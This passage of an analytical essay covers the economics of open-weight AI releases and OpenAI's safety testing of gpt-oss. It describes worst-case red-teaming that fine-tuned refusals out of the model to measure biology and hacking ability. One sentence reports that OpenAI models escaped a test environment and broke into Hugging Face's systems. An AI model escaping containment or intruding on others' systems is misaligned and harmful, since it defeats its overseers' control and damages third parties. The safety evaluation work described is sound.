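In a simple example, one leading firm sells a single flagship model of quality 1 and can serve any number of users at no cost. The total number of potential users is set to 1. Each user values a model at t times its quality, where t is the user's taste for quality and is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across users. A user with t = 0.8 would pay up to 0.80 for the flagship and up to 0.48 for a model of quality 0.6. Users choose the option worth the most to them after subtracting its price.

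Without a free model, people buy the flagship when their t is at least its price. The leader earns the most by charging 0.50. Half the users then buy, the leader's revenue is 0.25, and the other half go without.

Now suppose a free model of quality f appears. Everyone can have t × f for nothing, so the flagship is worth only t × (1 − f) more, and a user pays for it only if that extra value is at least the price p. The buyers are the users whose t is p / (1 − f) or higher, which gives

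leader's revenue = p × (1 − p / (1 − f))

Revenue is highest when p = (1 − f) / 2. At that price half the users still buy, and the leader earns (1 − f) / 4. A rival's free model with f = 0.6 cuts the leader's price from 0.50 to 0.20 and its revenue from 0.25 to 0.10, though the leader keeps all its customers. Users gain 0.225 in total, more than the 0.15 the leader loses, partly because people who had no model before now have a decent one.

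The rival's release also lowers the cost to the leader of releasing its own model. If the leader had published a 0.6 model when nobody else had one, it would have lost 0.15. Once the rival has published one, the leader loses that 0.15 anyway, so a matching release costs nothing more and may win it some of the free users. This fits the timing of OpenAI's change of mind after DeepSeek R1.

Winning all the free users is more expensive, because the leader has to publish a better model than the rival did. If it releases a model at 0.7, its flagship price falls to 0.15 and its revenue falls by 0.025 to 0.075. With 0.5 free users, the release pays only if each of them brings in more than 0.05 in some other way. That is a third of what a paying customer now brings in, which is a lot to expect from people who download a model and may never deal with the company again.

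The leader could release a model only slightly better than the rival's. Raising the quality of the best free model by d costs the leader d / 4 in revenue, and the release is worthwhile only if each free user is worth at least d / 2 to the leader. For a release at 0.62, that is only 0.01. In the example everyone switches for the smallest improvement, so the leader should win by as little as possible, but real developers don't abandon a model they have built on for a gain of a point or two.

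| Move | Best free quality | Flagship price | Leader's revenue | Who has the free users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No free model | None | 0.50 | 0.25 | Nobody |
| Rival releases at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Rival |
| Leader matches at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Shared |
| Leader releases at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.075 | Leader |
| Rival replies at 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Rival |
| Leader answers at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.025 | Leader |

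If the rival replies by publishing a 0.8 model, the leader's revenue drops to 0.05 and nobody uses its 0.7 model any more. How much the release hurt the leader depends on whether it provoked the reply. If the rival would have published the 0.8 model anyway, the release cost the leader a little money for a few months and made no difference after that. If the release provoked the reply, the leader has halved its flagship revenue and gained nothing.

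The leader can respond with a release at 0.9. Suppose each free user is worth 0.06 to it. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 is then profitable, since it brings in 0.03 and costs 0.025, and moving from 0.8 to 0.9 is profitable for the same reason. But at 0.9 the leader earns 0.025 from its flagship and 0.03 from free users, a total of 0.055, compared with 0.10 if both sides had stopped at 0.6. A leader that judges each release separately can therefore end up giving away a model nearly as good as the one it sells.

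### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that the flagship never improves, but real flagships improve every few months. Revenue depends only on the gap between the flagship and the best free model, so a leader that publishes a 0.7 model and raises its flagship to 1.1 returns to a price of 0.20 and revenue of 0.10. It would have earned more (0.125) by improving the flagship and publishing nothing, but doing both keeps its revenue from falling. This may be one reason OpenAI and Google each published an open model just before a stronger flagship.

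The claim that a matching release costs nothing also depends on every customer being willing to use the rival's free model, and some aren't. Until OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, an American bank that refused to run Chinese models could threaten to switch to nothing better than an ageing Llama. OpenAI gave it a much better alternative, and so stood to lose money from the customers who most valued an American open model. This is probably the most serious gap in the argument that counter-releases are free.

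A developer with one accelerator cares about the best model that fits on it. For that developer, gpt-oss-120b may have become the best free model, although larger Chinese models beat it. The analysis here misses this because it treats quality as a single number, which implies that releasing a model below the best free one would be harmless and pointless.

The example also assumes a single leading firm. When OpenAI publishes a model, it lowers the price ceiling for Anthropic and Google too. OpenAI bears only part of the loss but keeps whatever benefits come from having its name on the model, so a release is more attractive to it than to the leaders as a group. Running costs also affect the margin, because hosts charge to run free models, which raises the ceiling a little, and flagships are expensive to serve.

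### Fighting brands

Firms faced this problem long before AI. When a cheap competitor arrives, some launch a cheap product of their own, which marketers call a fighting brand, and others withdraw from the bottom of the market. *Multiproduct Quality Competition* (Johnson and Myatt, 2002) examines when each response makes sense, using the same description of buyers as the worked example.

The main device in this analysis is to treat a good product as a basic one plus a series of upgrades. The price of each upgrade depends only on how many people buy it. In the worked example, once a free model of quality 0.6 exists, the leader is selling an upgrade from 0.6 to 1. Nobody else can supply it, so the leader charges a monopoly price for the upgrade alone.

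Seen this way, a leader in the worked example has no use for a cheaper paid model. Suppose it offered a 0.8 model alongside the flagship. It would be selling two upgrades, from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1, and the best price for each would attract the same half of the users. Everyone who took the first would take the second. Johnson and Myatt prove a general version of this. If quality gets cheaper per unit as it rises, a monopolist sells only its best product, and as long as marginal revenue falls steadily with output, the arrival of a weaker competitor doesn't change that. (Marginal revenue is what a firm gains by selling one more unit, after allowing for the lower price on all the others. It falls steadily when tastes run evenly from 0 to 1.)

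A firm that already sold several products when the competitor arrived may drop the lowest-quality ones. These compete with the firm's own high-end products. The newcomer has no high-end sales to protect, so it will always compete harder for the bottom of the market. Johnson and Myatt give the example of the computer maker DEC, which stopped selling home PCs in 1996 to concentrate on expensive desktops and servers.

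Fighting brands are profitable when buyers fall into separate groups. Johnson and Myatt simulate a market in which 40% of buyers care a great deal about quality, as businesses might, and 60% care much less, as home users might. A monopolist there sells to 37.7% of buyers, nearly all from the first group, because a price low enough for home users would give up too much profit on businesses. If a competitor takes a few home users, the monopolist sells slightly less. But if the competitor enters on a large enough scale, businesses already have a cheap alternative, so the monopolist no longer protects much by staying out of the bottom of the market and may expand into it. In the published version, Johnson and Myatt (2003) reduce the choice to whether the competitor's arrival leads the incumbent to raise or cut its total output.

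IBM's laser printer is their clearest case. IBM sold one model, which printed ten pages a minute, until Hewlett-Packard brought out a cheaper printer. IBM responded with the LaserPrinter E, the same machine with software that slowed it to five pages a minute. Intel did something similar with its 486SX processor after AMD began competing with its older chips.

gpt-oss has some features of a fighting brand. Chinese open models had entered on a large scale and were mostly weaker than the leaders' flagships, and the people who wanted open weights (hospitals with confidential records, developers with a single chip) differed from those who paid for the strongest model. Johnson and Myatt also find that an incumbent won't offer anything worse than the competitor's worst product, but this is an easy test for OpenAI to pass, because Alibaba publishes some very small models.

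The comparison fails on price because IBM earned money on every LaserPrinter E, while OpenAI collects nothing when a host sells access to gpt-oss. IBM could also stop making the printer, but OpenAI can't recall the weights. The fighting-brand theory better explains the cheaper closed models that OpenAI and Google sell than the open ones they give away. In the theory, when marginal revenue falls steadily, the incumbent becomes more likely to abandon the low end as the competitor's best product improves, which gives some reason to expect fewer counter-releases. By July 2026 Kimi K3 was close to the leaders' flagships and OpenAI had not published a successor to gpt-oss, though safety concerns could explain the lack of a successor equally well.

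Johnson and Myatt's later article, *Determinants of product lines* (2018), allows firms' costs to differ. Depending on the assumptions, the outcomes range from every firm selling every product to firms whose products don't overlap at all. So the theory doesn't imply that a leader must answer a cheap rival with a cheap product.

### Cheap complements

A firm that gives a model away has to make money from it indirectly. The programmer Joel Spolsky gave the best-known account of how in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), on his site Joel on Software. Two products are complements if people use them together, like a computer and its operating system. When the price of one falls, demand for the other rises, so a company should want its product's complements to be as cheap as possible. Spolsky argued that the lowest price a market can sustain is the "commodity price", which arises when many competitors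 sell goods that buyers can't tell apart. "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements," he wrote.

Microsoft was one of Spolsky's examples. Many manufacturers came to make nearly identical PCs, and their prices and margins kept falling. Cheap PCs sold in huge numbers, and each one needed an operating system, which Microsoft sold. Spolsky gave eight examples in all, according to the online essay *Laws of Tech*, including IBM's and Hewlett-Packard's spending on Linux and Netscape's decision to publish its browser's code. He was trying to explain why large companies with a duty to their shareholders paid programmers to write free software.

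Competition among hosts drives the price of using an open-weight model down to the commodity level almost at once. This benefits companies that sell chips or cloud computing, including Google.

OpenAI has a weaker case because it mainly sells models, and a free model is more obviously a substitute for a paid one. Greg Brockman called gpt-oss "complementary" to OpenAI's other products, but in Spolsky's sense that is true only if people who have gpt-oss buy more from OpenAI as a result. Some might. A hospital could run gpt-oss on its own machines for confidential records and pay for GPT-5 where privacy isn't a concern. A developer who has learned how one OpenAI model behaves may find the next one easier to use. But a company that had been paying for o4-mini to do routine work could switch to gpt-oss and pay OpenAI less. Only OpenAI could estimate how many customers of each kind it has.

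In the worked example, each free user has to bring in 0.05. Two sources of this are sales of complements and the influence that Sam Altman hoped for.

Christopher Foster of the University of Manchester sees a broader motive behind these releases, which he calls "strategic market openness". In *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025), he compares publishing a model with outsourcing. The developer gives up part of the production chain, and other firms adapt the model to particular industries. He expects openness to last, and perhaps to grow, because firms compete so intensely for technological leadership.

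### Why firms open their weaker models

The worked example compares a paid product with a free one at a single moment. Economists have also studied how such competition develops over time, notably Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat in a 2006 article on Windows and Linux. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) cites their article among several works that link a firm's decision to open its software to the product's quality rather than to altruism.

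Their own contribution is to treat openness as a matter of degree. In their game, a company called the generalist has built a general-purpose model and chooses how open to make it, from 0 (not released at all) to 1 (everything published without restrictions). A level just above 0 represents a closed model that customers can use only through its owner. A second company, the specialist, then pays to adapt the model to a particular use. The more open the model is, the less it costs to improve.

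The two companies bargain over how to divide the revenue from the adapted model. Openness reduces how much of its share the generalist collects, since it can't charge for something anyone can copy. The generalist gains reputation instead, which Qiu and colleagues represent as a smaller fixed fraction of the model's performance. At an openness of 0.5, for example, the generalist receives half of its bargained share and half of the reputational reward. Openness also shifts the cost of running the model from the generalist to the specialist.

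In this game, the generalist keeps a strong model closed because the model earns plenty without anyone else's improvements, and opening it would give up a lot of revenue for a small gain in reputation. A weak model attracts few customers at full price, so the generalist opens it partway to encourage the specialist to invest. The generalist does better with a share of the improved product than with most of a poor one. Qiu and colleagues compare this with what developers do, and mention Google's habit of publishing less capable open models alongside its strongest closed ones.

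They then add a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness and fines firms that fall below it. With weak models, a moderate rule can leave both companies better off than no rule would. With strong models, a firm may pay the fine and stay closed, so the rule costs it money without increasing openness. If the fine and the threshold are both too high, the generalist withdraws from the market.

The game explains which model a firm would open better than it explains when the firm would open it. It includes no competitors, so it can't represent a defensive release. Qiu and colleagues say that adding rival developers could show when established firms turn to openness, but they leave that for later work.

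### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

The November 2026 revision of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a game with two periods and three companies. The incumbent is a developer with a model to sell. The deployer builds an application on that model for ordinary users, as the coding assistant Cursor does with several developers' models. The entrant is a competing developer whose model becomes available only in the second period.

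In the first period the incumbent sets a high or low fee per unit of use and decides how open to be. Openness covers documentation, tools, stable interfaces and licence terms as well as weights. The deployer then decides how much effort to put into adapting the model. More effort makes a better application, which people use more. In the second period the deployer compares the two developers' models and decides whether to switch.

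Openness makes adaptation cheaper, which increases use in the first period and therefore the incumbent's fee income. But some of what the incumbent publishes also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model later, because code for preparing data or testing often works with more than one model. Xu and colleagues give the example of ms-swift, a fine-tuning tool that handles both Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and a model DeepSeek built on it.

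Learning favours the incumbent. The more people use the application, the more the deployer finds out about the model's weaknesses and how to work around them, and this makes the same model cheaper to adapt the next time. Xu and colleagues write k for the strength of this effect. In the second period both developers charge the low fee and open their models fully, since there is no later competition to worry about. These terms cancel out when the deployer compares the two, and it stays with the incumbent if

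k × use in the first period ≥ openness in the first period

The left side is what the deployer has learned and would lose by switching. The right side is the help the incumbent's disclosures give the deployer in adapting the rival's model. Opening the model further encourages use and so raises both sides, but within the range that Xu and colleagues study, it raises the right side faster. A lower fee raises only the left side.

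The incumbent chooses among three strategies, called Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies the paper's formulas to one set of its illustrative values, in which the deployer earns 5 for each unit of use, the fee is either 2.5 or 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5.

| Learning effect (k) | Best strategy | First-period fee | Openness | First-period use | Deployer's choice in period 2 | Incumbent's total revenue |
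|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | Switches | 7.81 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Stays | 7.92 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | Stays | 9.00 |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so it earns what it can in the first period (Harvest). It opens the model fully to encourage use, charges the high fee and lets the deployer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the second period is worth competing for, so the incumbent keeps the high fee but cuts openness sharply so that its disclosures don't help the rival (Defend). When learning is stronger still, it charges the low fee and opens up again (Dominate). Heavy use then gives the deployer so much experience with the model that it stays even though the incumbent has published a lot. With these numbers, the incumbent moves from Harvest to Defend at a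 k of about 0.19 and to Dominate at about 0.24.

A rule that forces full openness can therefore backfire. An incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee and switches to Harvest. Adaptation in the first period can then fall even though the model is more open. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the loss outweighs the benefit of easier switching later. With the values above, the trap occurs only when k exceeds about 0.257, and their analysis stops at 0.267, so the range is narrow.

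Dominate also disappears if enough of the deployer's experience is useful with the entrant's model. Xu and colleagues represent that part of the experience with a second, smaller k, and with the same illustrative values, Dominate disappears once this k exceeds about 0.018. Some experience clearly does carry over, because tools such as LlamaFactory support more than 100 language models. But Xu and colleagues also cite a survey of 100 chief information officers, who reported that their investments in prompts, safeguards and automated workflows make switching harder. Xu and colleagues did not measure k. They propose an experiment that would give comparable teams different amounts of experience with one model and then time them on new tasks with that model and with a rival's.

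### How well this describes gpt-oss and Gemma

Xu and colleagues mention gpt-oss in their introduction as a case of a firm that kept its flagships closed and added open models, but their game can't represent that combination. Their incumbent has one model with one fee and one level of openness, while OpenAI sells a closed flagship and gives away an open model. The flagship looks like Defend, since OpenAI charges a lot for it and hides the full reasoning of its closed models, partly to protect its lead. gpt-oss on its own doesn't seem to match any strategy in the game, because an incumbent that collects no fee in either period earns nothing.

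The fee in the game is for a service that the developer runs itself. The game leaves out self-hosting, other hosts and any other income the developer might have. This setup fits Alibaba, Xu and colleagues' main example, which publishes Qwen and sells access to it on its own cloud. But OpenAI left the hosting of gpt-oss to other companies at launch. Xu and colleagues also assume that the two developers' basic models are about equally capable, whereas the usual counter-release is deliberately weaker than the flagship.

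The game describes gpt-oss better if the companies switch roles. Alibaba was the incumbent among developers who wanted open weights in August 2025, and thousands of them had already built on Qwen and knew how it behaved. OpenAI arrived second, with a fully open model and no fee, and had to persuade deployers to abandon what they had learned. Under the game's condition for staying, deployers with a lot of Qwen experience should stay with it, while OpenAI could win those who had only begun or whose tools work equally well with any model. Alibaba's openness would have helped OpenAI, since public code written for Qwen makes another model easier to adopt.

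Gemma is closer to Dominate than gpt-oss is. Google gives away the weights, publishes tools, rents out the machines that many developers run the models on, and sells Gemini to those who need more. But Dominate is profitable only if experience with the free model makes people more likely to buy the paid one. In the game, the free and paid models are the same. Gemma and Gemini share technology, and a developer's prompts may work on both, but fine-tuning done on Gemma doesn't transfer to Gemini.

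Google's change of licence in 2026 resembles the second period of the game, when both developers fully open their models because restricting a model would only make it less attractive.

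## How safety testing limits the strength of an open release

OpenAI and Google have to consider how people might misuse the weights, and this limits how good a model they can publish. The economic models don't include this limit, so a leader in them can release an AI model of whatever quality is most profitable.

OpenAI can't monitor, correct or recall a copy of gpt-oss on someone else's machine, so the only protection that comes with the weights is the model's training to refuse harmful requests.

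Developers have often judged the safety of their open models by how often they refuse harmful requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the released version, but a determined attacker would modify the model first. People had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. The safety of an open release therefore depends mostly on what the model can do without its refusals and how much more dangerous an attacker could make it.

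### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised training data and at least a million dollars for computing time, who couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch but could improve one that somebody else had published. The researchers used OpenAI's training system for reasoning models, which is probably better than anything most real attackers have. They worked on a nearly final version of the larger model and did not release the fine-tuned models.

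Wallace and colleagues judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling models that could cause severe harm. The framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that can speed up AI research. A model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, the main worry is that skilled attackers could automate the work that now limits the scale of their operations. The next level, Critical, is for models that could open entirely new routes to severe harm. They left out AI research because they thought gpt-oss was far from High in that area and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

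OpenAI researchers first trained a copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on general science questions. They then used public and in-house material to train a biology version that could search the web. They gave it four tests, most of which used harmless tasks as proxies for the skills an attacker would need.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against rival open models |
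|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Level with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 |
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on things only specialists tend to know | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | Level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Correcting mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
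| TroubleshootingBench | Correcting mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Clearly ahead of all three |

OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench for this study. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 laboratory procedures they had used that weren't available online, then added errors for the models to find. It's the most informative of the four tests because no model could have memorised the answers. Good experts outperformed gpt-oss on it. Fine-tuning made the model very good at answering written questions about dangerous biology but not at working out why an experiment had failed.

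Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on tacit knowledge and lower on every other test. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web access. After a wider assessment that included manual testing, SecureBio placed it below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", according to OpenAI's model card. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

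The cybersecurity version was a disappointment, or a relief. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges it did slightly better than the original gpt-oss, though the difference was within the margin of error, and OpenAI put it three points behind o3. The researchers also built five simulated computer networks that an attacker would have to break into in several steps. No model managed any of them unaided. (OpenAI's two accounts disagree on whether any model succeeded when given hints.)

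Specialised training helped so little because gpt-oss mostly failed by running out of time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. It had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access helped it make progress only 4% of the time, and other ways of improving its performance added four percentage points at most. Wallace and colleagues estimate that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could afford that when searching public code for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would risk exposing the attacker.

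OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, to review the method. It gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details and an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as urgent. TroubleshootingBench was one result. OpenAI turned down a request to use stronger scaffolding, the software that helps a model plan and use tools, in every test. It expected little gain, but better scaffolding is one of the easier ways for an attacker to improve a model after release.

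Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have underestimated the worst case. Their training sets were small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker could also continue the model's general training on the material OpenAI had filtered out. These are fair reasons to treat the scores as a lower bound, but OpenAI put far more effort into this test than a refusal test requires.

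OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such evidence, concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In effect, OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss because it met these two conditions.

### Marginal risk

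The condition about existing models is based on marginal risk, the extra danger a release creates beyond what people could do without it. If an attacker can already download Kimi K2, an equally capable gpt-oss gives them little new ability. The argument is sensible, and any regulator comparing the harms and benefits of a release would have to use some version of it.

Marginal risk depends heavily on when a developer measures it. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. SecureBio had finished its work by then, so OpenAI made the new comparisons itself and found that both models could compete with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If Altman had kept to his original plan of an early-summer release, the best evidence would have been SecureBio's results, in which gpt-oss was a few points ahead. OpenAI might well have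 released it anyway, since the lead was small. But waiting made the release look safer mainly because Chinese companies had published stronger models in the meantime.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can also justify a series of releases that is dangerous as a whole. Suppose the best open model scores 40 on some test of dangerous ability, a model counts as High at 60, and each new release beats the best existing one by three points. After seven releases, the best open model scores 61. No release added more than three points, and each developer could truthfully say that its own made little difference. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk.

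OpenAI's rule includes an absolute limit, so OpenAI would have stopped before 60. But its earlier releases would have raised the baseline for developers with no such limit. Whether that matters depends on what those developers would have done anyway, as does the profitability of a counter-release. If Alibaba and Moonshot publish the best models they can regardless of OpenAI, OpenAI's releases barely affect the series. If they are trying to stay ahead of American open models, each American release contributes to the next Chinese one.

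Benchmark scores also miss some of the marginal risk. Kimi K2 is many times larger than gpt-oss-120b and needs several accelerators, while gpt-oss-120b runs on one, so the smaller model would be more useful to someone with little money even if the two scored the same. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that ease of use might matter and that they measured only test scores. However, they did not maliciously fine-tune the rival models, so their comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead.

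The 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies similar reasoning to High-rated models. It allows the company to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a High-rated system without comparable safeguards, as long as loosening them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. How strong a model a leading firm can release therefore depends partly on what less careful competitors have released.

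### Gemma's safety tests

Google has published less about the worst case for Gemma. Wallace and colleagues cite the report on the first Gemma as an example of judging an open model by its refusals. That is slightly unfair, because Google said at the time that it had also assessed the model's ability to help with dangerous activities. When it released Gemma 3 in March 2025, Google said the model's improvement in science and mathematics had led it to test whether the model could help people make harmful substances. It said the results indicated a low risk.

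Google doesn't seem to have published a study in which it deliberately made Gemma more dangerous and measured the result. The lack of such a study was easier to defend for the early, weak versions than it is for Gemma 4.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer could instead train a model that never learns the dangerous material. OpenAI did a mild form of this for gpt-oss by filtering its training data, which included roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues tested the filtering by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, which was trained on the full datasets and performs about as well on general tests. After they trained the refusals out of both models, gpt-oss was no worse at biology, so the filtering had achieved little. They add that an attacker who restored the missing material might not gain much either.

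*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is more encouraging. The researchers removed text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and dangerous applications, much more thoroughly, and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest. The models had little knowledge of biological threats but were otherwise about as capable as models trained on unfiltered text. The effect of the filtering also withstood 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens, meant to teach the missing material, whereas safeguards that developers add at the end of training usually fail after a few dozen steps.

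The difference probably comes from how much each team removed, though the models also differ greatly in size, and a larger one may work out more from what remains. O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts it in the prompt or lets the model search for it. That is a serious weakness for gpt-oss and similar models, because web access accounted for much of the improvement in OpenAI's biology version.

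Another approach, modular training, aims to confine a body of knowledge to one part of the network so that a developer could leave that part out of a release. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called recent work by Anthropic and the research company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" promising for open-weight models. Nobody seems to have shown yet that the approach works in a model as strong as the leading firms' flagships.

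Filtering is also likely to work better for biology than for hacking. A biological attack depends on particular facts, and a developer can leave the documents that contain them out of the training data. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks of any kind, and every developer is trying to make its models better at those. A model that can find and fix a bug in a large program, work for hours and recover from mistakes has most of the skills it needs to exploit one. Programming is one of the main things customers pay for, so a developer can't remove the dangerous ability without making the model much less useful.

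### How strong an open model the rules would allow

OpenAI's best reasoning model, o3, was still below High when the company published gpt-oss, but the limit was already close in biology. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in July 2025, and it did the same with GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss came out. It could not have published GPT-5's weights under its own rules, because High models require safeguards that an attacker could remove from a downloaded copy.

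OpenAI's models also improved at cybersecurity within months. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, as a precaution, in its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex.

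Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026) reported that by August OpenAI had also given a High rating to GPT-5.6 Sol and to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for security work. The same month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

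OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a few vetted customers on 5 November. Its researchers had used the model to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. They also used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. OpenAI has reported 304 critical findings to the Linux developers and proposed fixes, but anyone else who had the weights would have no obligation to report the flaws they found.

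If OpenAI applied the gpt-oss rule unchanged, a new open model would have to stay below High even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI's last models below High in cybersecurity date from around the end of 2025. A new open model would probably have to be a little weaker than those, because fine-tuning could make it stronger, and that would put it roughly a year behind OpenAI's current flagship. In biology, OpenAI has been at the limit since mid-2025, so it would have to filter the training data much more thoroughly than it did for gpt-oss or accept a model that isn't much better than gpt-oss.

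Such a model could still be the best that fits on a single chip, but it would not match the strongest free models, such as Kimi K3. OpenAI also can't repeat its 2025 approach of giving away a model close to its second tier, because it now rates even Sol, its cheaper model, as Critical.

The two conditions in the gpt-oss rule have also begun to conflict. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. If so, open models reached the level of GPT-5.3-Codex between June and September 2026, though this is a rough inference because the institute's tests aren't the same as OpenAI's thresholds. An open model from OpenAI at that level would add little marginal risk, but it would break the absolute limit. A company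 that wanted to compete with Kimi K3 would be tempted to drop the limit.

OpenAI may change the rule. In August it said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The changes it described all tighten controls on its own training and research, and it did not say how the new version would treat open weights.

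### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic sells only closed models. After officials in Washington reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese models, Amodei explained in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* why he distrusts highly capable open models. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

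His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the strongest AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger doesn't depend on whether the weights are open, and a secret model built for an army could be the most dangerous of all. He also worries about people using AI for cyberattacks and biological attacks, and thinks open models can be riskier in this respect because their developers can't monitor them, restrict them reliably or withdraw them. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, "because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

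Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would show whether a particular open model is too dangerous, so nobody would have to decide about all open models in advance. This seems right in principle, but the tests would have to cover every country, because American testing can't undo a Chinese company's release of a model. Amodei accepts that China would have to take part and thinks it might, at least on biological weapons, since a pandemic would harm China too.

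Supporters of open models mainly reply that such models help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies had made this case in an industry letter that Amodei declined to sign. Nvidia, which led the effort, also founded an alliance that describes open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. It argues that defenders need AI they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines, especially in an emergency.

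In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with a closed model, but the model's safeguards blocked the work, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Hugging Face then turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, which it could run itself.

This shows that crude safeguards can hinder defenders, but open weights are not the only remedy. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. Vetted access lets the developer keep the weights and cut off customers who abuse the model. It is less useful to a company that needs help immediately and hasn't been approved, or that can't send its logs to an outside supplier.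 Keeping weights private also doesn't prevent every accident, since the Hugging Face attack came from models with unpublished weights.

The argument that open models help defenders is much stronger for software than for biology. A model that finds software flaws helps the people who fix them, and a company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. A limit on biological ability is therefore easier to justify than one on hacking, and filtering also works better for biology.

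Critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business from cheaper competition, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Amodei's opposition to a ban on Chinese models counts against this, since a ban would have helped Anthropic. Companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run their own models, and OpenAI is reportedly still lobbying against open weights, even though it signed the letter.

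Amodei's argument explains why Anthropic would not publish a flagship model, but not why it publishes no weights at all. By his standard, a small or old Claude model without dangerous capabilities would be a public good, and OpenAI and Google have both published models of roughly that kind. Anthropic may think that the testing isn't worth the trouble, or that even a weak free model would take customers away.

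## What the US government has done to encourage American open models

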